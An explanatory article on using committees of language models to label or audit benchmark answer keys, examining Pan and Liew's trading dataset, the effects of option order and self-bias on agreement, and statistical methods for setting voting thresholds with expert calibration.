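# Checking benchmark answers with a committee of language models, and how far its agreement with experts can be trusted

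## What a label committee does, shown on one financial benchmark

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A question and its answer options are called an item. The option that the benchmark's makers record as correct is the item's label, and the labels together form the answer key. A model's score is the share of items on which it picks the labelled option, so if a label is wrong, a model earns a point for picking that wrong option and none for picking the correct one.

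Benchmark makers increasingly use language models to produce or check labels. They have several models answer each item separately, accept an answer when enough models agree on it, and send the remaining items to human experts. The group of models is a committee, and the number or share of votes an answer needs to be accepted is the threshold.

MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected them by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark. One economics item asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. Net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself, but the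 item's label was the option in which both fall. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), two researchers, Liang Yue and Eric Vance, gave the item to 12 models. All 12 chose the correct option and so lost a point under the original key.

### How labels come to be wrong

Many wrong labels start as copying errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-annotate 100 questions from each MMLU subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark contains errors. In some items, the original source gave B as the answer and MMLU recorded C. Multi-line chemistry questions often had part of the question recorded as option A and were missing option D. Cutting questions from five options to four sometimes removed the correct one. Other items lost necessary context. One econometrics question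 refers to an "equation 16" that the item doesn't include, and many law questions rely on US law without specifying it. Some items also have two correct options, for instance because the two are synonyms.

Human labelling is expensive, so makers often assemble a benchmark from earlier datasets or generate it with software. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and found old mistakes that later benchmarks had copied unchanged, sometimes into many generated variants of the same question. Among the items they inspected by hand, the most common source of error was a mechanical rule for building items. One benchmark paired a very short response labelled correct with a detailed response labelled incorrect because the makers had inserted a flaw, but the short response could still be worse. They also found items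 with no single best answer, for which any label would be arbitrary.

Experts could check every item, but this would take a lot of time. In *UniCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, experienced competitive programmers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each of 113 problems, more than 30 hours in total. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), Gao, Yang and colleagues recruited 17 experts, who spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking university-level science problems. The final benchmark has 449 questions, so this comes to about two hours per finished question. Those problems are not multiple-choice and the reviewers also checked worked solutions, so a simple label check would take less time. Even at ten minutes an item, one reviewer would need more than 2,600 hours to go through MMLU once.

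Even after expert review, some labels remain unsettled. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models together to review all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many fields. They confirmed 668 items as they stood and repaired 1,143. They could not establish whether the other 689 were valid, in some cases because experts disagreed or because the answer depended on an unstated assumption.

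### Labelling new items and checking old ones

A committee can label new items, which have no trusted label yet, or look for errors in a published answer key.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark on international accounting standards, uses three language models to label data. Its dataset includes 11,161 items on which the models agreed unanimously and 8,837 that people annotated. To test whether the models' labels could replace human ones, the paper compares two versions of a system that matches items to accounting regulations, one trained on 1,616 human-labelled pairs and the other on 4,930 pairs on which the models had agreed. For regulations that were not in the training data, the model labels gave somewhat better results, with success rates of 40% against 36% in one setup and 48% against 32% in another. For regulations that were, the human labels did somewhat better. The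 confidence intervals (the ranges of true values that fit the data) overlapped throughout.

The authors conclude that unanimous model labels are a practical alternative to expert labels in this domain. That is reasonable for training data, but the model-labelled set was three times as large, so the result does not mean that a single model label is as accurate as a human one. Land and Bikel explain that a system trained on thousands of examples can tolerate some wrong labels because the noise averages out. In a benchmark, every label is treated as correct, so a wrong one directly affects the scores.

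When a committee checks a published key, its answers are used mainly to choose which items experts should review. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compares the answers of three models with the key of MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 items, all the usable answers agreed on an option other than the label. The paper calls these items candidates and leaves the verdict to human reviewers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, uses a lower threshold and flags an item when at least half of the models choose the same option against the key. It also describes this step as triage. The order of the list matters too when experts can't review every flagged question, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates detection methods by how many of the first *k* flagged questions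 turn out to be invalid, where *k* is the number that experts have time to review.

Checking an existing key and labelling new items differ in what happens when the models agree on a wrong answer. If the key's label is correct, the disagreement sends the item to an expert, who spends a few minutes on it and leaves the label alone. If the key contains the same wrong answer, the committee misses the error, but the benchmark is no worse than before. When the models label a new item, their wrong answer becomes the label and probably nobody looks at it again, so the committee can introduce errors that an expert would have kept out.

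Some benchmark makers use several models but leave each decision to a person. In the calibration stage of *FinTradeBench* (2026), which starts from 150 seed questions about company finances and trading signals, several models wrote candidate answers. A financial expert checked every candidate for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, then chose the best one and edited it where necessary. The models saved the expert some writing, but agreement between them did not determine any of the answers.

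### The Pan and Liew committee

Pan and Liew (2026), in *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, gave their committee much more authority. They wanted to train small, openly available models to make trading decisions, which required many questions with dependable answers. Such answers are hard to get in finance. A textbook question usually has an answer in the book, but a question about what to do in a particular market situation may have no agreed answer, and a sensible trade can still lose money.

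OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 based on trading textbooks and 400 on historical market data, and proposed an answer to each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Scout then each answered every question, gave a reason for each choice and flagged any factual errors in the items. They could also answer UNCERTAIN. The votes determined which of three tiers each item went into.

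| Tier | Items | Share | What happened to the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous: all three models agreed | 1,139 | 81.4% | Accepted without expert review |
| Majority: two models agreed | 158 | 11.3% | The two models' answer replaced GPT-4o's |
| No agreement | 103 | 7.4% | Experts decided |

The experts reviewed 103 items, settling 96 after revision and simplifying the other 7. The remaining 1,297 items, or 92.6%, received their labels without an expert. Reviewers in *UniCode* needed 10 to 20 minutes per programming problem. At that rate, experts would need between 230 and 470 hours to review all 1,400 questions, and between 17 and 34 hours to review 103. Trading questions may well be quicker to check, but the committee would still save about the same proportion of expert time.

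In the majority tier, the committee overruled GPT-4o. Where the third committee model sided with GPT-4o, the four models were split two against two, but the other two committee models' answer still became the label. This may often have been right, because GPT-4o wrote the question and could have built a mistake into it. But these 158 labels have weaker support than the 1,139 unanimous ones. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models would probably divide the items differently.

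Pan and Liew then carried out a random audit, in which experts review a random sample of items to estimate how many labels are wrong. The experts agreed with the label on 29 of the 30 items sampled. Pan and Liew take this result to suggest that a committee of models can approximate expert verification at scale.

A sample of 30 is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. The audit is also hard to interpret because Pan and Liew do not say which tiers the 30 items came from, or whether they included any of the 103 items that experts had already settled. A proportional sample of the 1,297 items that the committee had labelled would contain about 26 unanimous items and only 4 from the majority tier, too few to judge the tier where errors are most likely. If the sample also covered the expert-settled items, a few of the 30 would measure agreement among experts rather than the committee's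 accuracy.

They also don't say whether the experts saw the committee's answer before giving their own. In a blind review, the expert answers before seeing the label. An expert who sees the label first has the much easier task of deciding whether it is acceptable, and may accept an answer that he or she would not have chosen. This could make a real difference for questions about market situations, where two options can both be defensible.

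The paper also doesn't report how many experts reviewed the sample or how often they agreed with each other. The 29 out of 30 may measure agreement with only one person's judgement. If there were several experts, their agreement with each other would show how much agreement to expect from the committee. Other studies report both. For *UniCode*, five annotators rated the problems under a blinded protocol and agreed with each other 92.3% of the time. Gema and colleagues had three annotators label the same questions in five MMLU subjects, and found nearly perfect agreement in formal logic and clearly lower agreement in virology.

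The last gap is the rule for counting UNCERTAIN votes. If two models chose option B and the third answered UNCERTAIN, the item could count as a two-out-of-three majority, or as unanimous if the abstention is ignored. The MMStar audit leaves abstentions out of the vote, and 17 of its 134 "unanimous" items had usable answers from only two of the three models. Without the counting rule, readers can't tell how many of Pan and Liew's 1,139 unanimous items had three votes for the same option.

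The rest of the paper does not fill these gaps, although one experiment involves the committee. Pan and Liew trained a small open model on their dataset, then ran an ablation, which means they removed parts of their method to see how much the results suffered. The full model chose the labelled option on 82.38% of the test questions, while a model trained on the raw questions did so on 70.95%. The second model lacked the committee's verification, a four-stage reasoning template, and a set of altered copies of the questions that discourages the model from learning shortcuts. Removing only the template cut accuracy to 46.19%, and removing only the altered copies cut it to 76.67%. Pan and Liew never removed verification alone, so the gap of about 11 points between the full model and the raw-question model does not show how much the committee contributed, or whether it contributed anything.

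Test accuracy would be an awkward measure of the committee even in a cleaner experiment, because if the same committee labeled the test questions, a model could score well partly by learning the committee's mistakes. The paper's trading simulation avoids this problem, since market prices do not depend on the labels. In the simulation, the full model earned an average return of 7.64%, against 1.36% for the model trained on raw questions. But this comparison again removes all three components together, so it does not isolate the committee's effect.

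The larger models tested for comparison scored between 80.95% and 87.14%. The best, DeepSeek-v3.1, chose a different option from the label on about one question in eight. Some of these disagreements are surely the model's mistakes and others may be mistakes in the answer key, but we can't tell which are which from the scores alone.

Experts audited only 30 items, but the suggestion that a committee can approximate expert verification also covers more than a thousand other labels in the same dataset. If other benchmark makers adopt the method, it will also cover questions in fields where the models may be much weaker. When several models choose the same option, how likely is it to be correct, and how much expert checking does it take to find out?

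## Choosing the models and putting the questions to them

The chance that an agreed answer is correct depends partly on which models vote and what the benchmark's makers ask them to do. Pan and Liew's committee had three models from different developers. Mixing developers makes it more likely that one model will disagree with another's mistake. Models from different developers still share many mistakes, but models from the same developer tend to share more. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies committees of models that answer questions about images, therefore gives each model family a single vote, so a developer with five models on the committee has no more influence than a developer with one.

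Scale AI compared a group of models with a single model at checking proposed answers to expert-level questions, half of which were wrong. The company sells expert-labelled training data, so it has an interest in showing that its checks work. In the group, two models solved each problem separately and debated if they disagreed with each other or with the proposed answer, and a third model gave the verdict. On the company's most advanced dataset, the group caught 82% of the wrong answers, compared with 23% for the single model. The group also flagged more correct answers as wrong, by 29 percentage points on average.

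The false alarms matter more in a real benchmark, where most labels are right. If 50 of 1,000 labels were wrong, then at these rates the debate would catch about 30 more errors than the single model, but it would send experts about 275 more correct labels. The debaters read each other's arguments, so the result does not show how well separate votes would work.

The decision to keep an item may also depend on whose model checks it. Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to help build deliberately ambiguous data-science tasks. They then had Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apply the same checklist to the candidate tasks. Claude matched the final human decision to keep or reject a task 85% of the time, GPT-5.4 80% and Gemini 81%. These similar rates suggest that the tasks did not pass only because a Claude model was checking Claude's work. But the researchers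 kept 112 of the 149 tasks they screened, so if the check covered the same tasks, a model that approved everything would have matched the humans about 75% of the time.

Adding models from more developers can also lower a committee's accuracy if those models are weak, because weaker models can outvote a strong one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) formed all 455 possible committees of three from 15 models and compared each committee's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the best member on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 2 points below on a mix of easier benchmarks. Among six models of similar accuracy, however, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points.

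This favours a few strong models of similar accuracy over a large mixed group. The case is a little weaker than it looks from Chen's averages, because a benchmark maker without a trusted key doesn't know in advance which model is best. A committee also has to pick out doubtful items, and a comparison of accuracy doesn't measure that. But strong models seem better at this too, since disagreement among the strongest models predicts label errors best.

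### Why one model asked many times is not a committee

Asking one model the same question several times and taking its most common answer is simpler than using several models. The answers can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. This method, called self-consistency, often improves accuracy, but a model can still be consistently wrong.

In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave six general language models 1,700 questions from graduate-level and law exams. They put every question to each model in eight option orders: the original, the reverse and six random ones. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same in all eight orders for between 35% and 81% of the questions, and 17.8 to 21.5% of these unchanged answers were wrong.

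The test filtered out some errors, since the models' overall accuracy was only about 56 to 72%. A benchmark maker who accepted every stable answer would still have mislabelled roughly one item in five. The true error rate for a carefully run model could be lower, because these models ran at low reasoning effort and some of the answer keys may be wrong. The study also covered specialised models that pick an option directly, without writing an answer. One of them never changed an answer in eight repetitions of the original order, but 887 of its 1,700 answers were wrong.

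Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar problem in 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, in batches of 50 answers to the same question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of batches, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those batches. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

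Some of this consistency came from the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in all three orders for only 56% of them. The models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. This matters for Pan and Liew's dataset, where 76.9% of the correct answers were A or B and 4.2% were D. Models that all favour the early options would agree with each other and with this answer key partly because of that preference. Pan and Liew describe shuffling the options only in the training copies.

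Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined why a model's repeated answers agree when they are wrong. The model may simply lean towards a particular wrong answer. To test this, they estimated the leaning on each question from some of the model's runs, simulated independent votes with the same leaning, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in a held-out run. In Ding's data, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78% on competition mathematics, which is not multiple choice. For five openly available models, it reproduced nearly all the agreement on both.

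Taking more samples from a model does not correct its leaning towards a wrong answer. If a model picks the same wrong option 70% of the time, that option wins a vote of three samples 78% of the time and a vote of fifty samples over 99% of the time. The extra samples only measure the leaning more precisely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement is "graded evidence, not certification".

Repetition is still useful for testing each member. If a model changes its answer when the options move, the maker can record UNCERTAIN instead of a vote. The option order has to change between repetitions, because repeating an identical prompt can miss position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges and found two that were highly repeatable but strongly biased by position. It also makes sense to give each committee member a different option order, so that a shared preference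 for A doesn't look like agreement. Reordering doesn't work for items with options such as "both A and B" unless the maker rewrites those options.

### Which models to keep out

Pan and Liew kept GPT-4o, which wrote the items, off the committee. They chose older models for it because they wanted to test newer ones later.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the advantage a model has on a benchmark it made itself. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, then compared this ratio on the model's own benchmark with the ratio on a human-made one. On average, the ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The researchers traced the advantage to familiar wording, familiar topics and wrong labels. Wrong labels helped because the models repeated their labelling mistakes when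 they took the test. They accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

An item writer on the committee would therefore tend to vote for its own mistakes. A tested model on the committee would earn points for some of its mistakes, while a rival with the correct answer would lose points. The other members' votes reduce this effect but don't remove it. The advantage may also be largest in the areas where the model is weakest. In translation tests, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found more self-bias when models wrote the source texts in less common languages than when they wrote them in English, which they handle better.

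A committee of older models will probably get more of the hard items wrong. Pan and Liew's separation was also incomplete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was on the committee and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the tested models, while GPT-4o wrote the questions that GPT-5.1 later answered. There is no obvious favouritism in the scores, since the top model came from DeepSeek, whose models were not used to make the dataset. But a comparison of three models is too small to rule it out. A benchmark maker who wants a stronger committee could use the best current models and leave them out of the published ranking.

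### Answering the question or judging a label

A committee member can answer the item without seeing the label, or it can read a proposed label and mark it correct or incorrect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark on sending messages to the right department, used the first method. One family of models had produced the labels, and a model from another family then labelled all 322 test items blind, choosing the same label for 313. In six of the nine disagreements, the existing label was "other" and the new label was "technical", which suggests that the boundary between those categories was unclear.

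Asking models to judge a proposed label makes it easier for them to accept a mistake. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on faulty programs written by students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At these rates, a model that judged 1,000 labels, 50 of them wrong, would catch at most 12 of the wrong ones. Models may do better on multiple-choice items, where they can work out an answer and compare it with the label, than on feedback on code, which can be good in many ways. Asking them to answer without seeing the label ensures that they work out an answer of their own.

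Judging can be the better choice when an item has several acceptable labels. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) used three models to check whether the topic assigned to each forum post was present in it. A post can cover several topics, so asking for the single best one would have counted reasonable labels as errors. The committee approved 570 of 660 assignments, and the study's accuracy estimate of 93.5% assumes that all 570 were correct. If the models approved topics too readily, the resulting mistakes would be among those 570. Most multiple-choice items are supposed to have one best answer, so they don't need this method.

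### Uncertainty, reasons and tools

Pan and Liew's UNCERTAIN option was meant for items that did not contain enough information to answer. Without it, a model has to guess on these items, and its guess counts as much as a well-founded answer. But small changes in the instructions can greatly change how often models choose such an option.

Stoisser and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 data-science tasks, some of which did not say how the results would be scored. When the prompt simply allowed one clarifying question, the model asked one on every ambiguous task, but also on 87% of the complete ones. When the prompt allowed questions only if the task was otherwise unsolvable, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary ones, the model never asked. An UNCERTAIN option could be just as sensitive to wording, although abstaining from a vote is not the same as asking for clarification. Benchmark makers can test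 the prompt first on some sound items and some that they have deliberately broken.

It also helps to ask about faults separately. A model may be fairly confident about which option the writer intended and still be able to identify a second defensible one. In another of Stoisser and colleagues' tests, the data contained two columns that could each have been the intended prediction target. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working on 64% of these tasks, but its final answers never invited the user to correct its assumption. A benchmark maker who kept only the final answers would have missed those notes.

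Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers can improve the answer. In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised its accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Among its highly consistent GPQA answers, the error rate fell from 39% to 28%. Many newer models already reason before answering, so they may gain less. A short explanation also shows a human reviewer where two models began to disagree. It is less useful as evidence that the answer is right, because models can give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers, as Pan and Liew note.

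Code tools make the models' arithmetic more reliable, and search tools can find an accounting rule that changed after a model's training. But if the benchmark is public, a search may turn up the answer key, and then the model's vote merely repeats the label. Several committee members may also rely on the same mistaken web page. Makers who allow search should block copies of the benchmark and save the pages each model used.

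### Answers that software cannot read

A program usually has to extract the chosen option from each model's reply, and this step can go wrong. Chen first used a program that looked for the first option letter in the reply. It misread long answers, and correcting it changed Llama 4 Maverick's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), most of the replies without a readable letter had reached a 16-token length limit (a token is a word or part of a word).

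*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched each verdict for the word CORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains that word, the program counted every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The researchers noticed the error because a very small model appeared to have answered every question correctly. Checking the totals for implausible results like this takes little time.

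Missing answers can also change the outcome of a vote. About 9.7% of the verdicts in Jain and colleagues' study were unusable at first. Their majority rule accepted feedback only if at least 8 of the 14 models approved it, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. After the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts, the rule's largest error in estimating the share of a model's feedback that was valid fell from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8.

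A second model can reread the replies that a program fails to parse. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions about early literacy, and about 90% of the tested models never needed it. For Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest, the second model recovered 40 answers in English, of which only 15 were correct. Unreadable replies may therefore be more common on questions that a model can't answer. The second model should see only the reply, so that it can't solve the item itself. If it finds no clear choice, the maker can ask the original model once more and, if that also fails, record a missing vote. Software should not fill in missing votes automatically, especially not from the answer key, as happened in one case because of a software fault.

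### A sample prompt and a voting record

Zhai and colleagues used one prompt to solve each problem and another to extract the final answer. A prompt for a label committee can be short:

> Answer the multiple-choice question below. Work through the problem before choosing an option. If the question has a fault, such as missing information or two correct options, describe it. If you cannot determine the best answer, write UNCERTAIN instead of guessing. End your reply with these three lines:
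>
> REASON: one or two sentences
>
> FAULT: "none" or a short description
>
> ANSWER: one option letter or UNCERTAIN

Every member should get the same instructions, without the label or the other members' answers. For each vote, the maker should keep:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Item version, full prompt and option order | Shows exactly what the model saw and which option each letter stood for |
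| Exact model version, date, reasoning effort and other settings | Allows someone to repeat the vote |
| Complete reply, including any searches or code | Allows a corrected program to read the answer again |
| Chosen option in words, reason and reported fault | Gives reviewers something to check |
| Status (vote, UNCERTAIN, refusal, cut off or unreadable) and number of attempts | Keeps missing answers separate from real votes |

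Chen had saved the models' replies and could correct the scores without paying for new replies. Ding had no record of the exact model versions behind the original 265,000 answers, so had to run a smaller comparison with known versions to check that the main pattern still held.

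## Setting the threshold for accepting an answer

The benchmark maker applies the threshold once every member has voted. A threshold's coverage is the share of items it accepts without human review. A looser threshold has higher coverage and saves more expert time, but accepts more wrong labels.

| Rule | An option becomes the label when it has |
|---|---|
| Plurality | more votes than any other option |
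| Majority | more than half of the votes |
| Supermajority | a fixed larger share, such as two-thirds or three-quarters |
| Unanimity | every vote |

A committee of three allows only two distinct thresholds, two votes or three. Two votes satisfy a plurality, a majority and a two-thirds supermajority, while a three-quarters supermajority needs all three. In a committee of five, an option can win a plurality with two votes if the other three members each choose a different option. Unanimity becomes stricter as a committee grows. If members err independently and each is right 85% of the time, a committee of three is unanimously right on 61% of items, but a committee of ten is unanimously right on only 20%.

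The rule should also set a minimum number of votes, because otherwise one member could decide the label alone when the other two answer UNCERTAIN. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, asked panels of experts whether certain items needed changes. A panel reached consensus only if at least three experts voted and at least two-thirds of them agreed.

### The arithmetic for independent members

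Suppose three members answer items with four options, and each member is right with probability p = 85%. Mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, so a member picks each wrong option with probability e = (1 − p)/3 = 5%. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one member does not change the probability of a mistake by another.

| Outcome | Formula | Share of items |
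|---|---|---|
| All three choose the right answer | p³ | 61.4% |
| All three choose the same wrong answer | 3e³ | 0.04% |
| Exactly two choose the right answer | 3p²(1 − p) | 32.5% |
| Exactly two choose the same wrong answer | 9e²(1 − e) | 2.1% |
| No two agree | the remainder | 3.9% |

The 9 in the formula comes from multiplying three wrong options by three possible dissenters. About 0.06% of the labels in the unanimous tier would be wrong, compared with about 6% in the majority tier.

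On 1,000 items, a unanimity rule would send about 385 items to experts and let through less than one wrong label. A majority rule would send only 39 items to experts but let through about 22 wrong labels. Switching from unanimity to majority would therefore save about 16 expert reviews for each additional wrong label, which many benchmark makers might find acceptable.

### Comparing the arithmetic with real votes

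This model fits the results from Pan and Liew's committee poorly. The three members all agreed on 81.4% of items. In the model, almost all unanimous votes are for the right answer, so p³ must be about 0.814, and each member must be right about 93.4% of the time. The model then predicts about 249 items in the majority tier and 12 with no agreement, but the actual numbers were 158 and 103.

Two other imaginary committees fit the counts much better. In one, the members always get 80% of the items right and guess at random on the other 20%. In the other, all three members answer UNCERTAIN on 7% of the items, and each is right 95.6% of the time on the rest.

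| | Unanimous | Majority | No agreement | Wrong labels in the majority tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Liew's committee | 81.4% | 11.3% | 7.4% | Unknown |
| Same accuracy on every item | 81.4% | 17.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Certain on 80%, guessing on 20% | 81.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 75% |
| Abstaining on 7%, accurate on the rest | 81.4% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 1.5% |

Both committees reproduce the real tiers almost exactly, but the majority tier is mostly wrong in one and almost entirely right in the other. A benchmark maker therefore can't determine from the vote counts alone how many labels are wrong.

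The misfit suggests that the items differed a lot in difficulty or clarity, that abstentions were common, or both. The no-agreement items all needed revision or simplification, which is consistent with this. The figures for independent members help explain how a voting rule works, but they are not reliable estimates of a real committee's error rate. Models also share mistakes for reasons other than difficulty, so even unanimous labels are less reliable than the arithmetic implies.

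A more realistic model lets the members' accuracy vary from item to item. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) builds one from a committee's average accuracy, the correlation between its members' errors and how their wrong answers cluster. The model predicted the accuracy of the committee's chosen answers to within about 3 percentage points, on average, across seven benchmarks. Measuring the model's inputs requires items with known answers, and Liu suggests a few hundred. A benchmark maker with that many can also use them to measure the error in each tier directly.

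### Measured error in each tier

Liu compared two thresholds for a committee of four models from different developers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems without answer options, all four models agreed on 85.0% of the problems, and 0.5% of those answers were wrong. Requiring only three models to agree raised the share of problems with an accepted answer to 94.2% and the error rate among those answers to 1.5%.

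The average changes only slightly, but the added answers are much less reliable than the unanimous ones. The percentages imply that about 46 problems had exactly three votes for one answer, and that about 5 of those answers were wrong. Their error rate of about 11% is more than twenty times the rate among unanimous answers.

On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the same committee did much worse. About 30% of its unanimous answers were wrong, as were about two-thirds of the answers with exactly three votes. A well-run committee would probably have lower error rates, because this one's overall accuracy was 46%, which is surprisingly low for these models and may reflect a problem with the prompts or the scoring. Still, the results show why a benchmark maker should not rely on an error rate measured on another subject.

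Split votes are also less reliable than unanimous ones when the voters are people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert checked 120 labels from ordinary annotators on whether TikTok content was anti-immigrant. The expert agreed with 88.3% of the labels overall, but with 96.3% of the unanimous labels and only 71.8% of the split ones.

### Setting the threshold with expert labels

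To set a threshold from data, a benchmark maker needs a calibration set, a random sample of items that experts label without seeing the committee's votes. The sample should include extra items from the small majority tier. The maker then measures the error in each tier and chooses the loosest rule that keeps the error tolerable.

Suppose the experts label 200 unanimous items and find 2 wrong answers, then label 100 majority items and find 8. The measured error rates are 1% and 8%, but the samples may understate the true rates by chance. A cautious maker uses an upper bound, the highest true rate reasonably compatible with the sample. At 95% confidence, the upper bounds are about 3% and 14%. A maker who tolerates an error rate of 5% would accept the unanimous items and send the majority items to experts.

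The maker should apply the limit to each tier, not only to all accepted labels together, because a low combined error rate can hide a high rate in one tier. In this example, one in twelve of the labels added by the looser rule is wrong. With tiers the size of Pan and Liew's, there would be seven times as many unanimous items as added ones, so the combined error rate would still be under 2%.

How much error is tolerable depends on what a wrong label costs. If experts always found the right answer, reviewing a tier would be worthwhile whenever

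error rate × cost of a wrong label > cost of one expert review.

A benchmark maker willing to do 20 expert reviews to prevent one wrong label should review any tier with an error rate above 5%. Experts also make mistakes, so the calculation should use the committee's error rate minus the experts'.

If experts took 10 to 20 minutes per item, as the *UniCode* reviewers did, they would need about 2 to 4 hours to find each error in the majority tier of this example, and about 17 to 33 hours in the unanimous tier. Reviewing all 158 of Pan and Liew's majority items would take 26 to 53 hours. That seems worthwhile for a dataset that other researchers will reuse, and reviewing every item would remove the need for a precise estimate of the tier's error rate.

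A fixed cut-off chosen without expert labels can be too loose on one dataset and needlessly strict on another. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) had GPT-4o label texts and state its confidence, then replaced the less confident labels with expert ones. When they kept every label with stated uncertainty below 10%, the final error rate was 3.0% for the political bias of news articles but 10.1% for headlines about global warming. Halving the cut-off lowered the error rate on the headlines to 0.8%, but experts then had to label twice as many headlines.

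Their own method uses a sample of expert labels to set the cut-off for each dataset, so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. It met a 5% limit on both datasets. The limit applies to the whole dataset, including the expert labels, which the method treats as correct. If experts label half the items, a 5% limit would allow 10% of the model labels to be wrong.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the error rate among accepted labels instead. In the paper's tests, Qwen3-32B answered 21.4% of MMLU questions incorrectly. With 1,000 calibration items and a 10% error target, the method accepted 72% of the model's answers, of which 10.0% were wrong. On medical exam questions, it accepted only 38% at about the same error rate. Results varied much less with 500 calibration items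 than with 100, but using 1,000 helped only a little more. An error rate of 10% is too high for most answer keys, and a lower target would reduce coverage. The limit also holds only on average over repeated uses, so the error rate on any one dataset can exceed it.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a stronger guarantee. They study models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerable chance that the guarantee fails, δ. The method then looks for a confidence threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

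P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

To find λ, the method starts with a very strict threshold and checks the model's judgements against human ones in a calibration set, usually of 500 items. It calculates an upper bound on the disagreement rate among the items that pass the threshold. If the bound is no higher than α, the method tries a slightly looser threshold. It stops the first time the bound exceeds α and keeps the previous threshold. Because the order is fixed and the method stops at that point, testing many thresholds doesn't increase the chance of a false guarantee.

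The confidence measure resembles a committee made from one model. The researchers show the model a few examples of one person's preferences and record how likely it is to choose each response. They repeat this with examples from several people and average the results. If the model isn't confident enough, the item passes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the item is left unjudged.

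The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement and δ = 10%. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different random calibration sets.

| Rule | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 judgement | 100% | 0% |
| Accept when GPT-4's confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Use GPT-4 and the loosest threshold with measured disagreement below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
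| Use the full method, with three models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Taking a model's confidence at face value did even worse in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), where it never met an 85% target on two other datasets. Using a calibration set without an upper bound also failed about half the time, because a measured rate is about as likely to be too low as too high.

The number of committee votes for an answer can be used in place of a confidence score. The benchmark maker first tests the rule that accepts only unanimous answers and, if it passes, tests the rule that also accepts answers with two votes. The guarantee would cover the average over all accepted items, so the maker should still check the items with only two votes separately.

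The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the calibration items come from the same source as the items the committee will label. A random sample from a finished pool meets this condition, but a sample from last year's questions may not represent this year's. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) handles material that changes over time by sending randomly chosen items to experts throughout the labelling.

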